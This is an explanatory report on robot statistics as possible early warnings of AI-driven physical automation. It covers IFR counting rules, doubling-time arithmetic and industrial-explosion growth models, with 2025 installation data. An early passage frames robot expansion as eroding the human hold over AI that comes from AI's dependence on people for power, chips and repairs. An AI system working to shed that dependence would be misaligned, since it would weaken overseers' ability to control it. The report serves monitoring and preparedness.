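# Industrial and humanoid robot statistics as a leading indicator of physical automation

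## What is counted and what an early warning would require

Industry associations, market researchers and robot makers publish counts of the robots built, bought and used worldwide. Some people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) propose watching these counts, and the building of robot factories, for a sign that AI has started to do manual work on a large scale. Whether this would show, in time to act, that AI had begun to expand physical production depends first on what the counts measure. News reports about robots often mix up quantities that can differ by a factor of ten.

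Finance ministries, armed forces and people who worry about the control of AI would all want early warning of a rapid expansion in robots, which may or may not come. Software spreads quickly because a copy costs almost nothing, but houses, ships and power stations still need manual workers to build them, and the supply of workers grows slowly. If machines under AI direction took over that work, manual wages, the value of factories and the tax base could all shift within a few years. *Press Releases* from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade association behind the most widely used robot statistics, describes a Chinese Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 that already treats robots as a main driver of growth. Armed forces would care how fast a rival could replace lost drones, shells and ships. People who worry about the control of AI would care because AI systems at present depend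 on people to run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines. That dependence gives people some hold over AI, which would weaken as machines took over the work.

### Industrial, service and humanoid robots

The International Organization for Standardization defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes, for use in industrial automation. An axis is a direction in which the machine can turn or slide. In practice, most industrial robots are factory arms that weld, lift or assemble. IFR follows this definition with some changes, which its head of statistics describes in *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025). A factory can automate heavily and add few robots to the statistics, because the count leaves out machinery that serves only one larger machine and is controlled by it, such as a loader built into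 a machine tool. The count also leaves out dedicated equipment for assembling circuit boards and automated storage systems in warehouses.

Service robots do useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial automation, such as cleaning floors, carrying trays and moving boxes. IFR also has a simpler rule that a service robot does not produce anything. A wheeled carrier that moves parts around a factory is a service robot. If its maker mounts an arm on it, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the carrier as a service robot, so one machine appears in both sets of statistics.

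Definitions of humanoid robots are still new. IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, sent to makers, requires a robot to have a human-like torso, arms and human-like perception, to move about on legs or wheels, and to work autonomously, without remote control. Makers report machines up to 140 centimetres tall separately from taller ones. The survey's first result, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), was about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. That figure excludes consumer and military humanoids.

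### Five quantities that news reports confuse

Suppose a company announces that it will build 100,000 robots a year by 2030. That is its production target. It opens a plant that can make 10,000 a year, which is its capacity. In the plant's first year, the company ships 3,000 robots, and customers put 2,000 of them to work that year. These are its shipments and installations. Including machines from earlier years, 4,500 of the company's robots are then in use, which is the operational stock. A headline about the company's robots could use any of these five numbers and be accurate.

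Shipments and installations differ because a robot shipped during the year may still be on a ship at year-end, in a warehouse, or in the workshop of an integrator, a firm that builds robots into complete production lines. A reseller may also send it to another country without telling the maker. Müller explains that IFR wants installation figures but accepts shipment figures from suppliers that cannot provide them.

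The gaps are much wider for humanoids. IFR's figure for 2025 is 7,000 sales, while Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported an estimate of 16,000 "installations" from the market research firm Counterpoint. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, put production above 20,000 but found only around a tenth of those robots in real-world applications, with most of the rest in research, data collection and entertainment. IFR's form defines an installation as the start of productive operation at the customer's site. If Wang is roughly right, some 2,000 robots would meet that definition, and most of Counterpoint's 16,000 would not.

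Operational stock is calculated rather than counted in factories. Outside Japan, where the national association reports its own figure, IFR adds up the past twelve years of installations and assumes that every robot leaves service after exactly twelve years. Most of the 5 million industrial robots reported in IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) come from this calculation. Müller acknowledges that the assumption is rough, since a pilot study in 2000 suggested a service life closer to 15 years, while cheap recent models may last less than five. If cheap robots came to dominate, the published stock would include many machines that had already been scrapped.

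### Doubling times, flows and stocks

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 10 percent a year (g = 0.10) the doubling time is 7.3 years. The formula converts a growth rate and predicts nothing: it gives the time to double only if the rate holds.

Yearly installations are a flow that accumulates into the operational stock, so the two can have very different doubling times. A hypothetical country that has installed 100 robots a year for twelve years has a stock of 1,200 by IFR's rule. Its installations then begin to double every year.

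| Year | Installations | Stock at year-end | Growth of stock | Doubling time of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,200 | 0% | none |
| 1 | 200 | 1,300 | 8% | 8.7 years |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 800 | 2,300 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3,800 | 65% | 1.4 years |

In year 1, annual installations have doubled but the stock has barely changed. Someone who followed only the stock would see nothing unusual until year 2 at the earliest. If installations had doubled once and then stayed at 200, the stock would have taken twelve years to double.

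The flow of new installations changes earlier, but it is also volatile. Installations of industrial robots rose 31 percent in 2021, to 517,385, according to Robotics 24/7's *Industrial robots and cobots installs hit “all time high” globally last year*. At that rate, annual installations would have doubled every 2.6 years and reached about 1.16 million in 2024, but the actual figure was around 542,000.

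### Leading indicators, false alarms and misses

Economists call a series a leading indicator if it turns before the thing they want to predict. Builders need a permit before breaking ground, for example, so building permits fall months before work on building sites does. Hours worked on the sites are a coincident indicator of construction, and the number of finished homes is a lagging one. The OECD calls a series coincident if it typically turns within two months of the business cycle, leading if it turns earlier, and lagging if it turns later (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012, *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*). To count as leading, a series also needs an economic reason for turning early, as permits have.

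Permits are also one of ten components of the Leading Economic Index for the United States, which The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes every month. The index turns about seven months before the economy does, according to the group's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024). Despite its long record, it has been wrong. Ozyildirim (2022), in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, used it to project a recession starting around the end of 2022 or early 2023. In January 2024 The Conference Board still expected output to shrink in the second and third quarters of that year. The official chronology from NBER, the research bureau that dates American recessions, lists none after the recession of February to April 2020.

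That was a false alarm, a signal with no event after it, and other signals failed at the same time. *How were so many economists wrong on whether we'd have a recession?* (Clifford, 2024) reports an economist's list of misleading signals. It includes the inversion of the yield curve in 2022, when long-term interest rates fell below short-term ones, and a fall in temporary employment that began early that year and was still continuing in December 2024. The opposite error is a miss, an event that no signal preceded. The yield curve had no misses in the postwar record, since an inversion had come before every American recession, and this is partly why so many people believed it in 2022.

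Forecasters can check a recession signal against a long series of past recessions, measure its average lead and count its mistakes, but they have no such record for robot counts because no AI-driven expansion of physical production has ever happened. The case for any particular robot measure therefore has to rest on how robots come to be made and used.

### The event and the five tests

The event in question is a sustained fall in the doubling time of physical productive capacity because AI replaces or directs manual labour. Physical productive capacity means what factories, mines, building firms and power plants could turn out in a year. If it grows 3 percent a year, it doubles in about 23 years; at 25 percent, it would double in about three. The fall must be sustained so that a rebound like that of 2021 doesn't count, and AI must be the cause because cheap credit or a war can also make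 capacity grow faster. This event is more modest than the hypothesised industrial explosion, in which automated factories would build more automated factories and output would grow ever faster. An explosion would have to begin with such a fall in doubling time, but the fall could happen without leading to an explosion.

Gyomai and Guidetti's checklist for indicators includes economic significance, broad coverage, prompt and frequent publication, small revisions and a long unbroken history. University at Albany's *Leading Economic Indicators*, a set of teaching slides, adds a consistent lead and an absence of false signals. Neither list includes deliberate manipulation, which is a greater concern with robot statistics than with building permits. Five tests adapted from these lists suit robot statistics.

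An early warning has to move before the output it predicts. Targets come first, followed by factory capacity, shipments, installations and finally the stock of robots. Announcing a target costs little, while building a plant costs a lot, so plant construction is closer to building permits as a leading indicator. Installations come only shortly before the output they add, which makes them nearly coincident. Humanoid sales might come years before any output, or might lead to none. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate data for AI models.

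The second test is how soon the figure is published. IFR usually gathers data from January to about May for the year before, and it released the 2025 results on 24 September 2026. Robots that started work in January 2025 therefore appeared in the published data about twenty months later, and those that started in December appeared after nine. The useful warning time is the lead minus this delay. A measure with the seven-month lead of the American index and a nine-month delay would show the event two months after it happened. Delay also matters more as growth speeds up. Over nine months, capacity grows by 2 percent if it doubles every 23 years and by 68 percent if it doubles every year.

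Third, the measure has to separate AI-driven growth from an ordinary business cycle. Brazil's car industry installed 212 percent more robots in 2025 than in 2024. The formula, applied mechanically, gives a doubling time of about seven months, but IFR thinks the most likely cause was investment by Chinese carmakers, and the number of robots was under 2,100. Worldwide, IFR attributes demand to relocated factories, labour shortages and ageing populations as well as better AI. A total does not show how much each contributed. Identifying AI's share would take other evidence, such as robots spreading into tasks that earlier robots could not do, or growth that continued through a recession.

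The fourth test is coverage, or whether the count includes the machines that matter. IFR's industrial figures omit the dedicated equipment described above, and its humanoid figures omit military and remotely controlled machines. AI could also raise output without any new robots by directing human workers, for instance through a headset. A robot count would miss an expansion that began in one of these ways, even if the count were published promptly.

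Fifth, how hard is it to inflate the figure, or to hide what lies behind it? Most robot data come from the makers, who have reasons to appear large. IFR tells prospective participants that its statistics will help them in marketing and in talks with investors. The research firm IDC ranked the Chinese maker AgiBot first in humanoid shipments for 2025, with about 5,200. AgiBot's rival Unitree then announced more than 5,500 of its own, CGTN (2026) reported. Data can also be hidden for innocent reasons. To protect company secrets, IFR does not disclose any data point with fewer than four non-zero observations and, according to Müller, moves such numbers into a broader class or one marked "unspecified". If an expansion began inside two or three firms, their robots could be counted in the world total while the line for their industry or application showed zero.

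## Growth models in which robots build robots

People who track robot statistics have no past expansion to study, so they have to use growth models to get an idea of what would change first. Several recent models assume AI that can do all human work, including building robots, and in most of them output grows many times faster than it does today. Other economists expect a few hard tasks to hold growth back for decades. They disagree more about when, if ever, machines could take over the last of the manual work than about the arithmetic.

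### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how growth from robots building robots might begin and how fast it could become. Their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, was written for the research organisation Forethought, and they call it a rough research note. They expect physical expansion to follow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Manual work would be automated later than office work because it is more varied and few recordings exist of how people do it. Robots would also spread more slowly than AI systems, because a developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it is trained, but the first few million robots would take years to build.

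In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system follow what they do and advise them from moment to moment. The same data would help it to redesign factory processes and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Workers become about twice as productive, firms about three times as productive, and the manual workforce doubles as office workers lose their jobs and take up manual ones:

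2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to about 10.

The evidence for these factors is uneven. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. Estimates for the best firms run from 1.7 to 3.7 times the average, but some of that gap comes from better equipment, which advice alone would not supply. The two factors probably overlap, since productive workers make a firm more productive. No study supports the doubling of the workforce, and some readers of the note objected that many office workers would rather live on unemployment benefits than move into a factory. Other readers thought the estimate too low, because a few exceptional workers may be much further above average than the studies assume. Even if only the first factor held, physical output would nearly double without any new robots.

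The next stage in Davidson and Hadshar's account is autonomous robot factories. Robots and other machines would replace manual workers until a network of factories could make everything it needed to expand, including more robots. The factories would divide the work, with one plant making motors, for example, and another making the machine tools for the motor plant, so no single robot would copy itself. Humanoids might be common at first because most existing equipment suits the human body, but Davidson and Hadshar expect other shapes to replace them as people redesign factories for machines.

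The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Small things replicate faster than large ones. Bacteria can double in hours and fruit flies in days. The note concludes from such cases that the supply of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and an annual robot survey would be too infrequent to track growth that fast.

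### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the first doubling would take once robots could do all manual work. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control the machines.

The preferred method estimates how quickly existing factories could produce new equipment worth as much as they are. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value (the note mistakenly gives these figures in billions).

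5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

The estimated time is longer once we account for complex factories, which often take more than a year to build, and for the cost of labour, which the ratio ignores and robots would reduce but not remove. But automated factories could run day and night, which would shorten the time, and good AI management might cut it by a factor of two to four. With these corrections, the estimate is a year or less.

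Strictly, 2.1 years is a payback time. If each new factory immediately started producing more factories, the stock would double in about 1.4 years (2.1 × ln 2). Wear and tear, which the ratio also leaves out, would lengthen the doubling time.

The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much, and one with the skill of the best workers twice as much again, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000 per robot:

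100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

The note's summary table prints both ratios upside down, but its calculations are the right way round.

A doubling time of five months is too short, mainly because of factory costs. The $100,000 includes a small share of the cost of a factory, which the owner might recover over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owner would need to recover the cost in one year, and that share would be ten times larger. With a two-year doubling time, it would be five times larger, and a robot would earn $480,000 in those two years, enough to cover the larger share. Building faster also costs more, and doubling the robot population in five months would require builders to finish factories in weeks instead of the one to two years they take now. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it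 to about one because AI would also do the office work that goes into making a robot.

They rightly put less weight on this method because its inputs are so uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a similar calculation, in which a robot replaces a $50,000 job and returns $250,000 a year. It concludes that the robot population might double in months, and possibly faster than robots pay for themselves, since such returns would attract outside investors. All these calculations assume that a robot can do whatever a person can, and they value its work at today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs.

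The note gives a first doubling time on the order of a year in its main text, but a few years for the real world in its appendix. The appendix also cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which all went through periods of doubling about every two years.

### Learning curves and acceleration

If a robot cost half as much to make, the same factories could produce twice as many, and the growth rate would double. In many industries cost falls as producers gain experience, and a learning curve measures how much. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production must double before cost halves: 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy and about 3 for the economy as a whole. They conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

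That range makes a great difference. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. A thousandfold increase, which is ten doublings, would take ten years with no learning, seven and a half years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, and two years if it doubled after every one.

The data cannot narrow the range much. The only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish the numbers behind it. The figures for the whole economy, agriculture and computer chips measure cumulative research spending instead of units produced, so they are not comparable with the rest. Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data on robots. They also warn that factories and other machines may get cheaper more slowly than robots, in which case growth would speed up less.

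### A calculation from the accounts of American industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a longer argument for very fast growth in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an article in the online publication AI Frontiers. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and considers what would follow.

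Binder first argues that AGI would bring capable robots with it. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The machines were good enough but lacked cheap, competent control, which an AI that could do every remote job could also supply. Robot labour would also be cheap. If a $30,000 robot replaced a worker paid $30 an hour and ran around the clock, it would pay for itself in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar's figure is five months, almost entirely because their robot costs more than three times as much.

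The doubling time itself does not depend on that payback. Binder takes it from input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's series of posts on the subject, sets out the mathematics. If all output goes back into production, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. Ax is the materials and services the industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. The highest g that satisfies the equation is the fastest rate at which the whole system can grow, a quantity named after the mathematician John von Neumann.

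Suppose, for example, that an economy has a single industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of repairs, and needs 80 cents' worth of equipment. That leaves 45 cents to invest, so the growth rate is g = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56 a year. Since this growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or 1.2 years. Binder's full calculation gives the same growth rate when industry runs its equipment as it does now and buys robots and computing to replace its workers.

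Binder then adds other costs one at a time.

| Costs included (each row adds to the one above) | Doubling time, equipment used as now | Doubling time, plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing replace labour | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels cost more | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
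| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Consumption makes the largest difference, and it is a choice rather than a physical limit. Binder expects competing companies and countries to reinvest most of what they make. A later post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, also lets production methods adapt to cheap robot labour, which shortens the doubling time to four to eight months before accounting for consumption.

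Cheaper robots would speed up growth only slightly. On the fastest-growing path, robot making accounts for only 1.4 percent of output, against 17 percent for other machinery and nearly 20 percent for construction. Even free labour would raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61. A learning curve for robots alone therefore could not double the growth rate. Factories, machine tools and power plants would also have to become cheaper. Much more expensive robots would have a larger effect. In the series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, though Binder's article plays this down.

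The United States could not start at these speeds, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the changeover with consumption held at today's level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months of full automation, while output of utilities, mainly electricity, takes 4.3 years to double, or 2.4 if plants run day and night. The number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million by about the fourth year, broadly in line with the research group Epoch AI's estimates of robot supply. With realistic construction times and savings, electricity output doubles in four to five years.

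These growth estimates assume that a planner directs every investment towards growth and that robots can already do every job. Vasco Grilo made this point when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thought the work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

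The main economic case against an early explosion rests on "weak links", tasks that limit everything else because nothing can replace them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model around this idea and fit it to American data since 1950. Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that now make up a share s of the economy. Output would rise by a factor of

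(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 1 the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so tasks are poor substitutes. They estimate that office and other cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy. Infinitely productive AI in all of that work would then raise output by less than a fifth.

Binder replies that workers can move between tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. The formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain from automating 95 percent of tasks because it holds fixed the amount of work done on the remaining 5 percent. Binder is right that many workers would move, but some would first need time to retrain, such as an accountant becoming an electrician.

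In Jones and Tonetti's full simulation, workers move between tasks, but growth is still slow because machines take over new tasks gradually. If automation continues at its historical pace across American business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model thus allows explosive growth once machines can do every essential task. The main difference from Binder's model is that Binder starts with AI that can already do everything.

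Jones and Tonetti's historical inputs are shaky. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list each sector's tasks and judge when machines had taken them over, a method they call heroic. Even so, one result should worry anyone hoping for an early signal, because at the historical pace, a path that ends in explosive growth and one that ends in near-stagnation look the same for the next 75 years.

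Other models differ on where the weak links are. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named for the observation that seeing and grasping, which people find easy, are hard for machines. In its numerical example, AI automates cognitive work after about 11 years and physical work after 92. The gap comes from an assumption about how much computing physical tasks need, so the example is not a forecast. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the scarce resource is people's capacity to check what AI has done. This probably limits software and medicine more than the production of steel beams, which an inspector can test.

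In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, the data allow more automation, and owners reinvest in machines. Output then becomes infinite in finite time, the opposite of the result in Jones and Tonetti's historical case. This requires capital to accumulate, and growth stops if the stock of machines is fixed.

### Materials, regulation and buyers

Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in the cost of raw materials would slow growth only slightly. Oil is the exception, because building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the world's recoverable oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy with plants running day and night would double in about 1.5 years on solar power and batteries, or 1.4 years on nuclear power. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion*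 that the assumed four hours of battery storage would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

Another reader thought that factories for advanced chips would delay everything else because they are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but had not examined the question in detail. The objection about chips deserves more weight than the one about minerals, because a small industry can delay all the others if its product is essential and money cannot speed it up.

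Governments might also forbid or restrict the robots. Binder accepts that regulation would slow their spread but thinks no country could stop it for long, because the profits would be enormous and production would move to places that allowed it. A country that refused would also fall behind its rivals. This argument makes a permanent halt doubtful, but it doesn't rule out a delay of ten or twenty years. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, given that AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2050, but those years could be most of the time a government has to prepare.

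Demand could also limit growth. One reader of Binder's series doubted that anyone would want a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could absorb three or four doublings. Growth beyond that would need buyers who want much more. Another reader suggested states in an arms race, which could use almost unlimited amounts of hardware. That is plausible, but very long explosive growth would then depend on politics as well as technology.

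Funding for new machines could run short before demand does. Workers' savings finance part of this investment, and automation may cut the wages those savings come from. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point where the owners of machines and AI save enough from their own income to fund further automation. An economy could be highly automated without reaching that point. In their model, the shift of income towards owners can help bring about breakaway even when output falls at the same time, so rising output is not a reliable sign that an economy has reached it.

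### What robot counts would register

If AI-directed labour came first, output might rise several times over while factories installed robots at the usual rate. Robot density, the number of robots per manufacturing worker, could even fall. It would halve if the number of workers doubled and the stock of robots stayed the same. Output per worker and manual wages, which Davidson and Hadshar think might rise at this stage, would be better evidence.

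Robot counts would become a better indicator of physical automation once robots began to build robots. In Binder's model, the robot population passes 20 million at about the time that electricity output first doubles, compared with about 5 million industrial robots in the world today. A rise that large would be hard to miss if the count included the right machines, but Binder expects the new workforce to include self-driving excavators and cranes, which fall outside the IFR definition of an industrial robot. Orders for machine tools and metals also surge within months in the model, so their prices and order books might give an earlier signal than an annual survey.

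Growth in robot numbers can also be a false alarm. When robots are few, their number can double several times with almost no effect on output, because people still do nearly all the work. Davidson and Hadshar make the same point about the early transition, when robot doubling times would not yet match the growth of industry.

The construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI, shows how large an AI-driven expansion can become without appearing in robot statistics. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks it through spending and electricity use. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five technology companies invested more than $400 billion that year, mostly because of data centres, and were set to spend 75 percent more in 2026, a pace at which spending doubles in 15 months. Their spending already exceeds global investment in oil and gas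 production, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

Data centres' electricity use is growing more slowly. It rose 17 percent in 2025, while electricity demand worldwide rose 3 percent. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' consumption will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3 percent of world demand. IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000. Shortages of equipment and slow grid connections are holding construction back, much as Binder's model would suggest, since power supply is the slowest part of the economy it describes to expand.

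Data centre construction adds to the robot count only through the few arms that factories buy to make servers and electrical equipment. It is also not yet an example of physical automation, because people still put up the buildings and install the machines. AI is the reason for the construction but does little of the manual work. If AI began to direct the building crews, or robots began to replace them, spending and electricity figures might look much the same at first. Detecting the change would require data on how many people it took to build each data centre.

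## Industrial robot counts: the annual survey and the faster series

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR, and nearly all of the growth over 2024 came from three industries in China. IFR's annual survey is the broadest count, but its results come out nine months after the year ends. Trade associations in North America and Japan publish robot orders within weeks. In the third quarter of 2026, those orders grew two to three times as fast as installations had in the last annual survey.

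### How makers' reports become a world total

IFR sends robot makers two questionnaires a year. Makers report the robots they installed in each country by application, such as welding or painting, in one and by customer industry in the other. IFR's statisticians check that the two sets of totals agree, compare them with figures from national robotics associations, and remove duplicates. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, describe the procedure and cite estimates that the survey covers more than 90 percent of the world market. Their review is mostly independent, though Schneider had a second post at VDMA, the German engineering association that houses IFR's statistics department.

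IFR requires its members to report, while reporting is voluntary for other makers. Ten national and regional associations supply figures for companies that do not report directly. Müller notes that legal restrictions allow China's association to report only its own members' robots. A new Chinese maker that did not join the association or answer the questionnaire could therefore be missing from the count for some time.

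The survey covers only robots sold on the open market, which is a more serious gap for anyone watching for robots that build robots. Jurkat and colleagues point out that robots a company makes for its own factories do not enter the data. Amazon, the usual example, had more than 200,000 mobile robots in its warehouses at the end of 2019 and sold none of them, but IFR would class those as service robots anyway, not industrial robots. The gap does affect factory arms, and the autonomous factories that Davidson and Hadshar imagine would probably keep many of their first robots.

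IFR's confidentiality rule conceals less than it seems to, because as of 2021 it did not apply to figures for continents or the world, or to any figures for the stock of robots. A country could therefore show no new robots in an industry in a year when its stock there rose. Someone who suspected a surge at two or three firms could look for such mismatches, or add up the figures for the countries on a continent and compare the sum with the continent's total.

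Each edition also revises earlier years, usually slightly. The first figures for a year come out in June and cover only a small part of the world. On 18 June 2026, IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) put American installations for 2025 at 38,000, up 11 percent. By September the figure was almost 38,500, up 12 percent. For China, IFR gave only a rough estimate in June of about ten times the American number, which would be some 380,000, and the September figure was 354,000. IFR published robot density last, on 12 November.

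### What the stock figure assumes

Instead of removing machines after a fixed term, as IFR does after twelve years, economists usually assume that equipment wears out a little each year. To compare the two approaches, Jurkat and colleagues worked out the yearly rate of wear that IFR's figures imply:

δ = 1 − (R<sub>t</sub> − I<sub>t</sub>) / R<sub>t−1</sub>

Here R<sub>t</sub> is the stock at the end of year t, I<sub>t</sub> is the number of robots installed during that year, and δ is the share of the previous year's stock that dropped out. Between 1993 and 2019, δ averaged about 7 percent a year for the world as a whole and 4 percent across individual countries. Many economists who study robots use 10 percent.

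The choice matters most when installations are growing. Factories bought far fewer robots twelve years ago than they do now, so few robots reach the age at which IFR removes them from the stock. In 2025, new installations equaled about 13 percent of the previous stock and the stock grew by 9 percent, so only about 4 percent of it dropped out. If 10 percent had dropped out, the stock would have grown by 3 percent.

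Robots with no industry recorded made up an average of 19.7 percent of the world's stock from 1993 to 2019. The average of the countries' individual shares was higher, at 45.2 percent, mainly because of small markets with poor records. Reporting has improved since 2005, and the country average fell from 74 percent before that year to 34 percent afterwards. But in Germany and France the share rose from almost nothing around 2005 to about 13 percent in 2019, and in Italy it reached 24 percent. These gaps weaken one of the better tests for AI's influence, whether robots are spreading into industries that never used them, because some of the first robots in a new industry would probably be recorded without an industry.

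IFR also does not adjust its counts for quality. A robot installed in 1993 counts the same as one installed in 2019, even if the newer one does work that once took several machines. If better AI software let today's 5 million robots do twice as much, the stock would still be 5 million. IFR used to publish price indices for robots. Between 1990 and 2005, prices fell by 40 to 60 percent, depending on the country, and after adjusting for quality, by more than 75 percent. IFR stopped publishing the indices because they took too much work and raised confidentiality problems.

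### China and the rest of the world in 2025

Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that 603,000 industrial robots were installed worldwide in 2025, up from 254,000 in 2015. Annual installations therefore grew by about 9 percent a year, doubling roughly every eight years. The stock of robots in operation also rose 9 percent, passing 5 million. The largest markets moved in very different directions.

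| Market | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |
| World | 603,000 | +11% |

Subtracting China from the world total leaves the installations everywhere else:

2024: 542,000 − 295,000 = 247,000

2025: 603,000 − 354,000 = 249,000

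The increase of 2,000 is less than 1 percent, and next year's revisions could erase it. Japan installed about 8,500 fewer robots than the year before, and installations in the European Union fell by 11 percent. Gains in the United States, India, Brazil and elsewhere just about made up for these declines.

China's increase was almost as concentrated. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics makers there installed 96,400 robots (up 16 percent), carmakers 78,900 (up 38 percent), and the metal and machinery industry 78,700 (up 44 percent). Those growth rates imply that electronics makers installed about 13,000 more robots than in 2024, carmakers about 22,000 more, and metal and machinery firms about 24,000 more. These add up to about 59,000, China's whole increase, so gains and losses in other industries cancelled out. Food and drink makers,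 for instance, installed 37 percent fewer robots after installing 86 percent more the year before, and installations in textiles fell by 92 percent.

These are mostly industries that have used robots for decades, and ordinary causes could explain the growth. IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits the national robotics strategy that China adopted ten years ago. Foreign suppliers sold 27 percent more robots in China and Chinese brands sold 15 percent more, so the growth did not come from a few local firms with a new kind of machine.

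China installs so many robots that the world total is a poor guide to any other country. If American factories doubled their installations in one year, the world total would rise by about 6 percent, a little over half of its increase in 2025. The American figure is therefore worth following separately for anyone who expects an AI-driven expansion to start in the United States.

### Flat years and forecasts

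Before 2025 the count had hardly changed for three years. After the rebound of 2021, installations peaked at about 553,000 in 2022 and were 2 percent lower in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Ito, IFR's president at the time, wrote in the newsletter *President's Report* that installations "trended sideways" in 2024.

AI advanced quickly in those years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and much stronger models followed within months. Few of the robots that factories were buying could use these models, since most industrial arms repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. The flat count correctly reflected that AI was not yet expanding physical production. Because AI also improved while the count was flat, its improvement in 2025 is very weak evidence that it caused that year's rise.

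IFR also publishes forecasts, which combine economic conditions, technical progress and the opinions of large robot makers, large users and national associations. A committee of robot suppliers is responsible for them. The forecast in the 2025 edition was too low, although suppliers might be expected to exaggerate. IFR predicted 575,000 installations in 2025, up 6 percent, and more than 700,000 a year by 2028 (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The actual figure for 2025 was 28,000 higher. IFR had predicted only about half of that year's growth, even though it published the forecast in late September, when almost three-quarters of the year was over.

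The 2026 edition forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026, a rise of 9 percent, and 806,000 in 2029. If growth is steady between those years, installations would reach about 750,000 in 2028, well above the previous edition's forecast. IFR raised its starting point but kept nearly the same expected growth rate after the first year, around 7 percent.

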